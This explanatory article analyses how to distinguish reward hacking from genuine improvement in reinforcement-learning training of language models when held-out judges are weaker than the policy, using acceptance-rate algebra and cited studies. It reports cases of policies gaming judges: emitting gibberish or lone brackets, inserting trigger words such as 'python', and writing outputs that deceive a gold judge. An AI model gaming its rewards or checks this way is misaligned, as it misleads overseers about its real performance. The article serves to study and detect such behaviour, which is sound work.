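# Telling reward hacking from real improvement when the held-out judges are weaker than the model

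## What can it mean when training reward rises and held-out scores do not?

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a judge gives each output a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. To check that a rising reward reflects better work, developers often use a second judge that plays no part in the training. Sometimes the training reward rises while the second judge's scores stay flat or fall. The usual interpretation is reward hacking, meaning that the model has found a way to score well without doing better work. That interpretation is often right, but it assumes that the second judge can recognise better work, which may not be true once a model is more capable than the judges available to check it.

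### How a judge's scores train a model

The policy is the model being trained, and the training judge is whatever produces its reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that developers have to build a judge because most language tasks have no equivalent of the rule that decides who won a game of Go. The reward has to come from data or from another model instead.

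Some judges are reward models, which are trained on human choices between pairs of outputs and return a number. Others are language models prompted to grade an output. For mathematics and code, the judge can be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as lossy stand-ins for what the developer wants, because each can give the same score to outputs that differ in ways the developer cares about. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both get full marks.

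A policy might be trained to write solutions to school maths problems, with a language model as the judge. The judge receives the problem and the solution, but no answer key, and outputs yes or no for whether the final answer is correct. A yes earns a reward of 1 and a no earns 0. In one step of group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, the policy writes several solutions to the same problem. If it writes eight and the judge passes two, the average reward is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts that average from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.43. This gives about +1.7 for each passed solution and −0.6 for each failed one. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the passed solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

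That calculation doesn't use the true answer. If one of the two passed solutions was wrong, training reinforces it exactly as much as the right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of imperfect judges, observe that the algorithm amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including mistakes.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on this task. One problem required adding 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy set out every step properly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge almost five times its size passed the answer. Passing a bad output is a wrong acceptance, or false positive, and failing a good output is a wrong rejection, or false negative.

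### Why developers hold a second judge back

A training judge's own scores cannot expose its mistakes, because they rise whether the policy gets better at maths or at producing sums like the one above. In one of Wang's set-ups, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained against a judge twice its size. The share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while true accuracy on the same problems fell from 61% to 59%. The policy had room to improve, since the same recipe with the answer key as the reward raised its accuracy by about five points.

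A held-out judge scores the policy's outputs but never supplies its reward, so training does not directly push the policy towards that judge's particular mistakes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses one verifier to supply the training rewards and another, "golden" verifier to evaluate the policy's responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three leading models from different families to reduce their dependence on any single evaluator. They call the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

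Developers can hold out prompts as well as judges, and it helps to distinguish the two. The acceptance rates above came from the training judge, applied to problems outside the training set. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead applied a held-out judge to training problems. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 of these problems, had the policy generate new answers, and gave the answers to GPT-4o, which was not used in training.

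The best available measure of true quality is a reference standard, which papers often call "gold", such as an answer key, a formal proof check or a set of expert labels. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition-style maths problems with answer keys. Except in one comparison run, they used the keys only to measure how far the judge's reward drifted from the truth. Outside such experiments the key is usually missing, since a developer who had one would train on it.

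Reference standards have errors too. Wang checked 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the answer-matching program had marked wrong, and found that the program was mistaken in 5.7% of them. Some language-model judges come close to being reference standards. In Huang and colleagues' check of 1,000 examples, GPT-4o, when given the target answer, agreed almost perfectly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement). Grading is much harder without the target answer, especially for a judge that solves fewer of the problems than the policy does. The capability gap is how much better the policy is than the judge when both attempt the task.

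### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard example of training reward and held-out scores diverging. Human labels were too expensive for the measurements it needed, so it used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then trained a policy to raise a proxy's score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell.

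For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting policy and the current one, a measure of how far training has moved the policy's outputs. Roughly, α represents the improvement from optimizing the proxy and β the damage from optimizing it too hard. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β moves the peak to a larger d. In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β shrank as the proxy grew, so a policy could be trained further against a larger proxy before the gold score began to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar outputs. A proxy that has learned that longer answers tend to be better will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

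*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern, using the large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When the training judges scored outputs without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the gold score began to fall.

This curve does not necessarily describe every run in which a held-out score declines. The 2022 experiment defined quality as the gold model's score, so when that score fell, quality had fallen. A weaker held-out judge is only another proxy. Its score could fall because the work got worse or because the judge could no longer follow it, and the curve would look the same in either case. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a related limit of their setting, which leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

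### Four readings of a score gap

A score gap is a high or rising training reward together with flat or falling held-out scores. At least four things can produce one.

The familiar explanation is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the training reward by exploiting the judge's errors without improving the quality the reward was meant to measure. Huang and colleagues documented a crude case. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check maths answers and placed it behind a rule-based checker to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's scores, which later dropped steeply. The policy had learned to output a lone curly bracket or a long stretch of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted as correct.

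Errors in the judge are not enough to cause reward hacking. The policy also has to be able to find and reproduce whatever triggers them. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and the policy's score on a standard maths test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with clean rewards. The subtitle of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also mentions robustness to erroneous rewards. A high error rate in the training judge is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a given run is hacked.

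True quality may also have risen without the held-out judge detecting it. For example, the maths policy might start to solve harder problems by a method the judge cannot follow, and the judge might fail the answers because it cannot confirm them. The documented examples are more mundane. A rule-based checker with "3 hours" in its key may reject "180 minutes". Huang and colleagues found that such checkers rejected about 8% of the correct answers from the strongest models they tested, a larger share than for weaker models. This is evidence that good work can lose more marks as models improve. It does not yet show that a weak judge can turn a gain into a falling score, because the score also depends on how often the judge passes bad work.

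Training reward can also rise while held-out scores do not because the two judges apply different standards. Kenton and colleagues had their training judge grade only the final answer, not the reasoning, so the maths policy could skip steps without losing reward. A held-out judge told to require a complete argument would score the same solutions lower, although neither judge would have misapplied its own standard. On medical and science questions, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using a checklist preferred the trained model, while judges giving an overall verdict preferred the model from before training. They count this as reward hacking too, because the checklist omitted important failures. A developer who wanted exactly what the checklist listed could call the same run a success. A more capable judge would not settle that disagreement, because it depends on what the developer wanted.

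The last possibility is that the gain is real on the training prompts but does not carry over to new ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a policy that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. The policy was scored with verifier-based rewards on both training and validation problems. Training reward kept improving while validation reward diverged from it, peaking at 0.581 at step 430, a pattern consistent with overfitting. Kenton and colleagues found a much larger gap between training and validation reward when the answer key supplied the reward than when a language model did, and they do not know why. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting can be placed under the same law as hacking, with the score on a finite set of samples as the proxy.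 It is listed separately here because a perfect judge would not remove it.

Training gains can seem not to generalize when training and testing sample the policy's answers differently. In 11 of Wang's 12 set-ups, the accuracy of the training samples rose, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly improved in any of them. Training sampled answers at random from the policy's distribution, while the held-out test used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step. In the four set-ups that Wang checked, training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers the policy already favoured.

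A single run can include both real improvement and reward hacking. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the policy's accuracy on validation problems started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67%, peaked at about 73%, and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy improved at first and later hacked the reward, so whether the run looks like improvement or hacking depends on which two checkpoints one compares.

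### Errors about an output and errors about a run

A judge can be wrong about a single output, while a person reading the curves can be wrong about the whole run. Calling a run hacked when its gain is genuine is a false alarm, and mistaking a hacked run for a genuine gain is a missed hack. The term "false positive" is ambiguous because it can mean either a false alarm, which rejects good work, or a judge's wrong acceptance, which lets bad work through.

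The two levels connect, and the connection depends on which judge makes the mistake.

| | Wrong acceptance (passes a bad output) | Wrong rejection (fails a good output) |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge | Reinforces bad work and can open the way to hacking | Withholds reward from good work and slows learning |
| Held-out judge | Can hide a hack, leading to a missed hack | Can hide a gain, leading to a false alarm |

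A training judge that rejects correct answers can also push the policy into odd behavior. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that started answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

Weak held-out judges can wrongly accept outputs as well as raise false alarms. Wrong acceptances get less attention, but they also matter, and even a strong judge makes them. When Liu and colleagues switched the training judge to one that reasons before scoring, the resulting policies earned very high scores from the gold judge too, but inspection showed that they had learned to write outputs that deceived it. An observer with only the training and gold-judge scores would have seen no gap and missed the hack.

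## Can a judge's weakness alone make a better model score lower?

A judge's weakness alone cannot make a better model score lower if weakness only means making many mistakes. A judge with fixed error rates will make a real gain look smaller, but the score will still rise on average as long as the judge accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. The score can fall while the outputs improve only if the judge's error rates differ on the new outputs or its errors are concentrated on particular kinds of output. Simple algebra shows how large the change must be and what to measure to detect it.

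### The acceptance identity

Take a judge that passes or fails each output. Let q be the share of the policy's outputs that are good, t the rate at which the judge accepts good outputs, and f the rate at which it wrongly accepts bad ones. Its wrong-rejection rate is 1 − t. Every accepted output is either good or bad, so the acceptance rate a is

a = t·q + f·(1 − q) = f + (t − f)·q

This is a straight line in q that runs from f, when every output is bad, to t, when every output is good. Its slope, t − f, is Youden's index (J), a measure from medical testing. A perfect judge has J = 1, a judge that guesses at random has J = 0, and a judge with a negative J accepts bad outputs more often than good ones.

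*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses the identity to compare two models. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, a difference of Δq in true quality changes the score by J·Δq. With t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, a 20-point gain in quality raises the score by 14 points. With t = 0.60 and f = 0.50, the same gain raises it by 2 points. On a few hundred outputs, sampling noise could make that 2-point rise look like a fall, but scoring more outputs would fix this.

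A judge's accuracy doesn't reliably show how much it shrinks the differences between models' scores. Collot and colleagues describe two judges looking for safety violations in a set where only 8.3% of outputs had one. The judge with 90% accuracy had a J of 0.49, while the judge with 85% accuracy had a J of 0.61 and would therefore preserve more of any real difference between models.

Fixed error rates can also make a strong model look worse than it is. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a judge with t = 0.90 and f = 0.30, which overstates true accuracy below 75% and understates it above. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in real judges, which overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and gave stronger models too little credit. A model's score can still rise as it improves,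 even when the judge understates its accuracy. With Lee and colleagues' error rates, an improvement in true accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the score from 78% to 84%.

So anyone who explains a falling score by saying "the model has surpassed its judge" is making a claim about t and f on the new outputs. Usually the claim is that t has dropped because the judge now rejects good work of a kind it doesn't recognise. In the extreme case, t has dropped below f, and further improvement in the model would lower the score even if t and f then stayed constant.

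### From 48% to 42%

Suppose that at the start of training q = 0.40, t = 0.90 and f = 0.20. The held-out judge accepts 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 48% of outputs. Later in the run the training reward is much higher, and the held-out judge accepts 42%. All the later rows below are consistent with 42%.

| What happened | q | t | f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 48% |
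| Quality fell, error rates unchanged | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 42% |
| Quality fell further, and the hack partly fools the held-out judge too | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 42% |
| Quality unchanged, judge rejects more good outputs | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 42% |
| Quality rose, judge rejects many more good outputs | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 42% |
| Quality rose, judge makes more errors of both kinds | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 42% |

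It helps to split the change in score into the part due to quality and the part due to the judge. Writing 0 for the start and 1 for the later checkpoint,

Δa = J₀·Δq + q₁·Δt + (1 − q₁)·Δf

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives an equivalent formula for teams comparing an old and a new version of an AI product. If quality really rose to 0.60, that alone would add 14 points to the score. The score fell by 6, so changes in the judge's errors must have lowered it by 20. If f is unchanged, t must have dropped 33 points, to about 0.57. If f has doubled to 0.40, the extra wrong acceptances add 8 points, so t must have dropped further, to about 0.43, which still leaves J slightly positive.

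These changes are large enough that an expert who read a few dozen of the rejected outputs would probably notice them. The judge would have gone from passing nine in ten correct solutions to passing fewer than six in ten.

Small gains are much easier to reverse. In Schultzberg's example, 65% of the new version's outputs are good, compared with 63% of the old version's, and the judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.05 on the old version's outputs. If the judge is 3 points less likely to accept good outputs from the new version, the new version scores 0.25 points lower than the old one. Scoring more outputs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. A team that knew only that neither error rate had shifted by more than 3 points could conclude that the true change was between −3.8 and +3.2 points.

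The risk depends on which checkpoints a developer compares. Late in a run, true quality may change by a point or two between neighbouring checkpoints, so a slight change in the judge's behaviour is enough to make the better one score lower. The judge's errors would have to be much larger to hide a 20-point gain over the whole run.

### Why more scores do not settle it

The acceptance rate is one number that depends on three unknowns, q, t and f. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) write out the likelihood of a set of judge labels, and the three unknowns enter it only through the combination f + (t − f)·q. (They count failures where this example counts successes, but the algebra is the same.) A million more verdicts would therefore give a more precise estimate of the 42%, but every row of the table would still fit it. Adding the training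 judge's score does not help either, because it adds a second equation but also that judge's own t and f, which makes two equations with five unknowns.

If t and f are known, the identity can be turned round to recover quality:

q = (a − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect screening tests since 1978. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges, estimating t and f from a small set of outputs that people have labelled. In the running example it gives (0.42 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 0.31. The calculation uses the judge's error rates from the start of training, so the result shows that quality fell only if those rates have not changed since, which is the point in dispute.

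Lee and colleagues state that their correction requires the judge to treat good outputs the same way in the labelled set and in the new data, and likewise for bad outputs. They think this is reasonable because evaluators normally keep the same judge and prompt. But during training, a policy's outputs can change a great deal even if the judge and prompt stay the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides evidence that the assumption can fail. Mistral Large graded two smaller models' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, and the interval around the lower figure included zero. A judge's error rates therefore depend on which model it is grading. In the more troublesome of the two subjects, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference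 when the true difference was positive. In simulations with a low J and a large enough mismatch in error rates, the correction did worse than the raw scores.

Labeling outputs from both checkpoints solves this problem. Schultzberg shows that it identifies t and f separately for each version, and Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Smaller changes need more labels to detect. With 50 good outputs from each checkpoint, a drop in t from 0.90 to 0.57 would be about four times its standard error. A 3-point drop would need roughly 900 from each to reach twice its standard error.

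### Being weak on hard problems is not enough

Giving easy and hard problems separate error rates reveals a gap in the usual argument against the judge, which is that it cannot follow the policy's solutions to harder problems. Shen and colleagues fit separate rates for groups of outputs in this way because a single pair of rates mixes cases of different difficulty.

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions to easy problems, 40% of correct solutions to hard ones, and 20% of wrong solutions to either. At the start, 36% of all outputs are correct solutions to easy problems and 4% are correct solutions to hard ones. Overall t is about 0.90 and the score is 48%, as before. The policy then learns to solve more hard problems, and correct solutions to these grow from 4% to 24% of all outputs. Quality is now 0.60, and overall t has dropped to 0.73, as predicted in the case against the judge.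 But the score has risen to 52%, because each new correct solution replaced a wrong solution to the same hard problem, and the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions to hard problems but only 20% of wrong ones.

If the set of problems is fixed and the judge's error rates on each kind of problem stay the same, a real gain can lower the score in only two ways. The first is a trade, where the policy gets better at hard problems but worse at easy ones. Suppose it gains 20 points from hard problems and loses 8 from easy ones, so its quality rises by 12. The judge's score reflects 20% of the gain and 75% of the loss, so it drops by 2.

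The other is that the gain comes on problems where the judge scores wrong answers above right ones. This happens whenever the judge has a mistaken answer of its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers to mark other models, and the judge passed wrong answers when the model being marked had made the same mistake. For example, suppose a judge has the right answer to 60% of questions. The policy is right on the same 60% and shares the judge's mistake on another 20%, so it scores 80%. If the policy then learns the right answers to that 20%, its true accuracy rises from 60% to 80% while its score falls from 80% to 60%.

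Here the fall comes entirely from the judge's lack of knowledge. Overall t fell from 1 to 0.75, while f fell from 0.5 to 0 because the policy no longer makes the mistakes that the judge shares. J therefore rose from 0.5 to 0.75. A developer who checked only whether J had held up would conclude that the judge was not at fault and wrongly declare the run hacked, so it is worth checking t and f separately.

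If neither of these applies, the judge's error rates must have changed on problems of the same kind. Some feature of the outputs, such as length, notation or method, must now affect the verdict.

### Random errors and errors tied to the output

Youden's index also helps to predict what happens when a flawed judge supplies the reward. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed group relative policy optimisation with a judge that makes random mistakes. Good outputs earn an average reward of t and bad outputs an average of f, and subtracting the group's average leaves the gap between them at J = t − f. If J is positive, training makes good outputs more likely. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative it gets worse. In their model, as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up, so a judge with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many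 steps as a perfect one. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, it switched from improving to getting worse at J = 0, as predicted.

This explains why a policy could still learn maths with 40% of its rewards flipped, since t was 0.6 and f was 0.4, giving a J of 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, learning stopped at 50%, where J is zero. They also list results that fit less well. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% of rewards flipped, although J was 0.4. In Rad and colleagues' own experiments at J = 0.3, policies finished at 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. One Qwen maths model gained 21 points on a standard test from entirely random rewards, and researchers still dispute why.

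The larger limitation is the assumption that errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given the true verdict, it does not depend on the question or the output. Such errors keep t and f constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on the question or the output, for example on a keyword, a format or how close a wrong answer is to the right one. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid these errors, which changes t and f.

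To see what difference this makes, they trained policies on arithmetic with checkers that were each perfect except for one planted flaw. When the checker also accepted any output containing the word "python", the policy started writing fake code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy mostly added the word to otherwise valid working, and its accuracy stalled below the level that clean training reached. Another checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer had a lower error rate at the start but produced a worse final policy. J measured before training would have ranked those two checkers in the wrong order.

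A positive J can also hide bugs that ordinary test suites reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models against real code tests that let some wrong programs through. Wrong programs did not take over, which is what Rad and colleagues' theory predicts when J is positive. But in one run, close to half of the reward for programs that slipped through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks.

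Random errors in the held-out judge cannot turn a gain into a fall, so the judge can explain a falling score only if its errors are systematic, as the training judge's must be for hacking to occur. Training changes the length, format and wording of the policy's outputs even when it doesn't reward fooling the held-out judge, and a judge that is sensitive to these changes may start rejecting good work. Anyone who blames the judge should be able to name the property it penalises and show that correct outputs with that property fail more often than correct outputs without it. How often weaker judges err in this way has to be measured.

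### Pairwise comparisons

Many held-out judges compare two outputs, say one from the current policy and one from the starting policy, and pick the better. As Fiedler points out, the acceptance identity carries over, with the win rate in place of the acceptance rate. Let π be the share of pairs in which the new output really is better, and suppose the judge picks the better output with probability c, whichever policy wrote it. The new policy's win rate is then

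½ + (2c − 1)·(π − ½)

If the new policy's output is better in 70% of pairs and the judge is right 60% of the time, the new policy wins 54% of comparisons. A weak judge brings the win rate closer to 50%, but it cannot lower a better policy's win rate below 50% unless it is wrong more often than right or its errors favour the worse policy's outputs.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) distinguishes close pairs from pairs with a clear winner. When a judge gives different verdicts on a close pair from run to run, the inconsistency is harmless because the noise averages out. Mistakes on clear pairs tend to push an output's score in the same direction each time, so they distort the ranking.

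*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a judge can systematically misrank outputs. In the paper's model, the judge compares quality plus a bonus for some feature of presentation, such as elaborate wording. The better output loses more than half the time whenever the other's bonus exceeds the difference in quality, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Given pairs with equally good content, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer every time. Across 15 judges, this preference was common in the cheap ones and absent in the leading ones. A policy that learned to write tersely could therefore improve and still lose to its earlier, wordier version when a cheap judge compares them.

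Nobody can tell from the comparisons alone whether this has happened. In Xu and colleagues' model, raising the quality of every elaborate answer and lowering the judge's bonus for elaboration by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. They checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and every possible split between quality and bias fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

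## How do a weaker judge's errors change as the model improves?

Judges reject more correct answers as problems get harder, and accept more wrong answers as the model they judge gets stronger. The most detailed evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models judged one another's answers. The results suggest that a weak judge usually overrates a strong model and misses real gains mainly on problems it cannot solve itself. By contrast, programs that compare answers with a key rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones.

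### Fifteen models judging one another

Fourteen of the models were open-weight, with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the fifteenth was GPT-4o. Each model attempted each of 4,444 problems 64 times. The problems came from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, and all had known answers. The researchers picked eight of each model's attempts at each problem, half correct and half wrong where possible, and had all 15 models judge them. A judge saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. It wrote out its reasoning, then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

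The study counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the answer key. It measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of the 15 models. This let the researchers estimate t, the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers, and f, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, separately for easy and hard problems and for weak and strong models.

### Hard problems and wrong rejections

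Judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers as problems got harder, in all three subjects. The share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi cite the study's finding that 49.0% of verdicts on correct answers were rejections in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest.

Because they had no answer key, the judges often worked out their own answer and compared the solution with it. A judge whose own answer is wrong then fails a correct solution. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match afterwards. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of which would restore the match, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, got this right. GPT-4o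 also counted six balls, two of them favourable, but concluded that the answer was 1/5 and failed the solution.

Another model checked GPT-4o's reasoning for mistakes of this kind and found them in 39.1% of its wrong rejections on hard problems. That leaves most of the wrong rejections unexplained, and some may not be errors. The prompt asked judges to look for any mistakes in a solution, but the study used only the final answer to decide whether the solution was correct. A judge that rejected a lucky guess, or a right answer with faulty working, would therefore be counted as wrong. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of the correct answers on hard problems, especially multiple-choice ones.

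A judge that compares answers with its own can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only solutions that agree with it. It rejects every correct solution, so t = 0. If the two wrong options are equally common among wrong solutions, it accepts half of those solutions, so f = 0.5 and J = −0.5. With ten options, f drops to about 0.11 and J rises to about −0.11. In open-ended maths, where two wrong answers rarely match, f and J are both close to zero.

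Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain one of their results. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of t and 1 − f) fell below one half on the hardest reasoning problems in ordinary language, some of which had only three options. A model that learned the right answers to these problems would score lower with these judges, which is the reversal that the acceptance identity allows when J is negative.

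The judges were still better than chance on hard maths. For problems that the models solved between 10% and 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 as judges became more capable. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it levelled off at about 0.3. If its error rates stayed fixed, such a judge would score a 20-point improvement on these problems as a gain of about 6 points.

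Judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging them, and the relationship was nearly linear across all problems. It did not hold at either end of the difficulty range. In one band of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged almost equally well. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. The capability gap therefore only roughly predicts how well the judge will mark the policy's work.

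### Stronger models and wrong acceptances

The strength of the model being judged mattered most for wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every judge.

The researchers estimated f using only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so this result was not due to the stronger models making their mistakes on harder problems. For each problem, they drew one wrong answer per model, then repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

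Wrong answers from weaker models often contained visible errors. Another model checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers, and found these less often as models improved. For example, one problem asked for the probability that two numbers, each picked from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge caught the error. Stronger models tend to make a mistake early, such as leaving out a case, and reason consistently from there, so the judge reads a well-organised solution with no visible slip.

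A more capable judge did not always catch more errors. On reasoning problems in ordinary language, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B each caught fewer than half of the strongest model's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller judge, caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers.

Correct answers from stronger models were slightly more likely to pass than correct answers from weaker ones. This counts against the idea that judges penalise strong models for being hard to follow. However, the comparison used only problems that every model, including one with 2 billion parameters, had solved at least once in 64 attempts. It therefore leaves out problems that only the stronger models could solve, where a new ability would first show up. The results on difficulty are more relevant to those problems, and they show that judges reject many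 more correct answers on harder problems.

Together, these patterns usually favour the stronger model. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and the judge accepts 95% of those. If the policy's mistakes become more convincing, so that f, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, rises from 0.32 to 0.83, the score rises from 64% to 89% even though half the answers are still wrong and the judge still accepts 95% of the correct ones. A developer who relied on this judge would be more likely to miss a hack than to raise a false alarm.

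Very hard problems would be the exception. If a judge accepts only 51% of correct answers to such problems, it would give an improved policy a lower score if it accepted more than 51% of the policy's wrong answers to them. The 83% figure for Qwen3-32B's mistakes suggests that this could happen, although it comes from different problems. A developer who suspects it should measure t and f on the hard problems alone, using the current policy's answers.

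### How far the pattern has been tested

Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with Qwen3-235B, two reasoning models, and two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem first. In each case, judges still accepted more correct answers on easier problems and more wrong answers from stronger models. Unlike the other judges, the reasoning models also caught more errors on easier problems.

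In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, between 60% and 65% of the errors made by the three best judges were wrong acceptances. The wrong rejections were concentrated in competition maths and general reasoning. In competition maths, the judges occasionally rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation, which is direct evidence that a judge can reject a good solution because the method is unfamiliar.

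All of this evidence compares different models on a fixed set of answers. A policy in training might change in other ways, particularly if its reward encourages a certain style. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey runs to September 2026, regard it as a hypothesis that answer-key checkers become less accurate as the policy changes. They find support for it mainly in Zhou and colleagues' study of judges without an answer key.

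### Checkers that mostly reject

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used programs that compare a maths answer with an answer key. When one of these programs accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But on average the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers, and only 78% on one demanding dataset. The earlier figure for the strongest models, about 8% of correct answers rejected, is an average for just one of the programs.

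Huang and colleagues attribute the larger losses for stronger models to complex questions that only those models can solve and whose answers are harder to match by rule. A program decides whether two expressions are equal using a list of rules that doesn't cover every case.

Small details of a checker's software can greatly affect which correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. White space and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

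These wrong rejections slow down training. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a rule-based checker, then repeated the training with a small language model rechecking every rejected answer. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. The accuracy figures compare the best checkpoint from each run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. On general science questions, where the rule-based checker accepted only 47% of correct answers, rechecking raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

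Such a program has an advantage as a held-out judge because it accepts hardly any wrong answers. When the policy replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, the score cannot fall, even if the program rejects the new answer, because the old one earned nothing either. The score can fall during a genuine gain only if the policy also changes answers that the program used to accept, for instance by switching from radians to degrees. This is easy to check by reading some of the answers that passed at the first checkpoint and failed at the later one.

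Checkers written by language models can also reject too much valid work. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents. Every model's checkers, including those from GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting bad work. Across the models, checkers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of bad ones. On average, they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions to tasks about calling software tools, but only 40.2% on coding tasks.

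A checker can resist attempts to fool it and still be a poor judge. On one group of tasks in *VerifierBench*, the checkers written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the solutions designed to cheat, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid ones.

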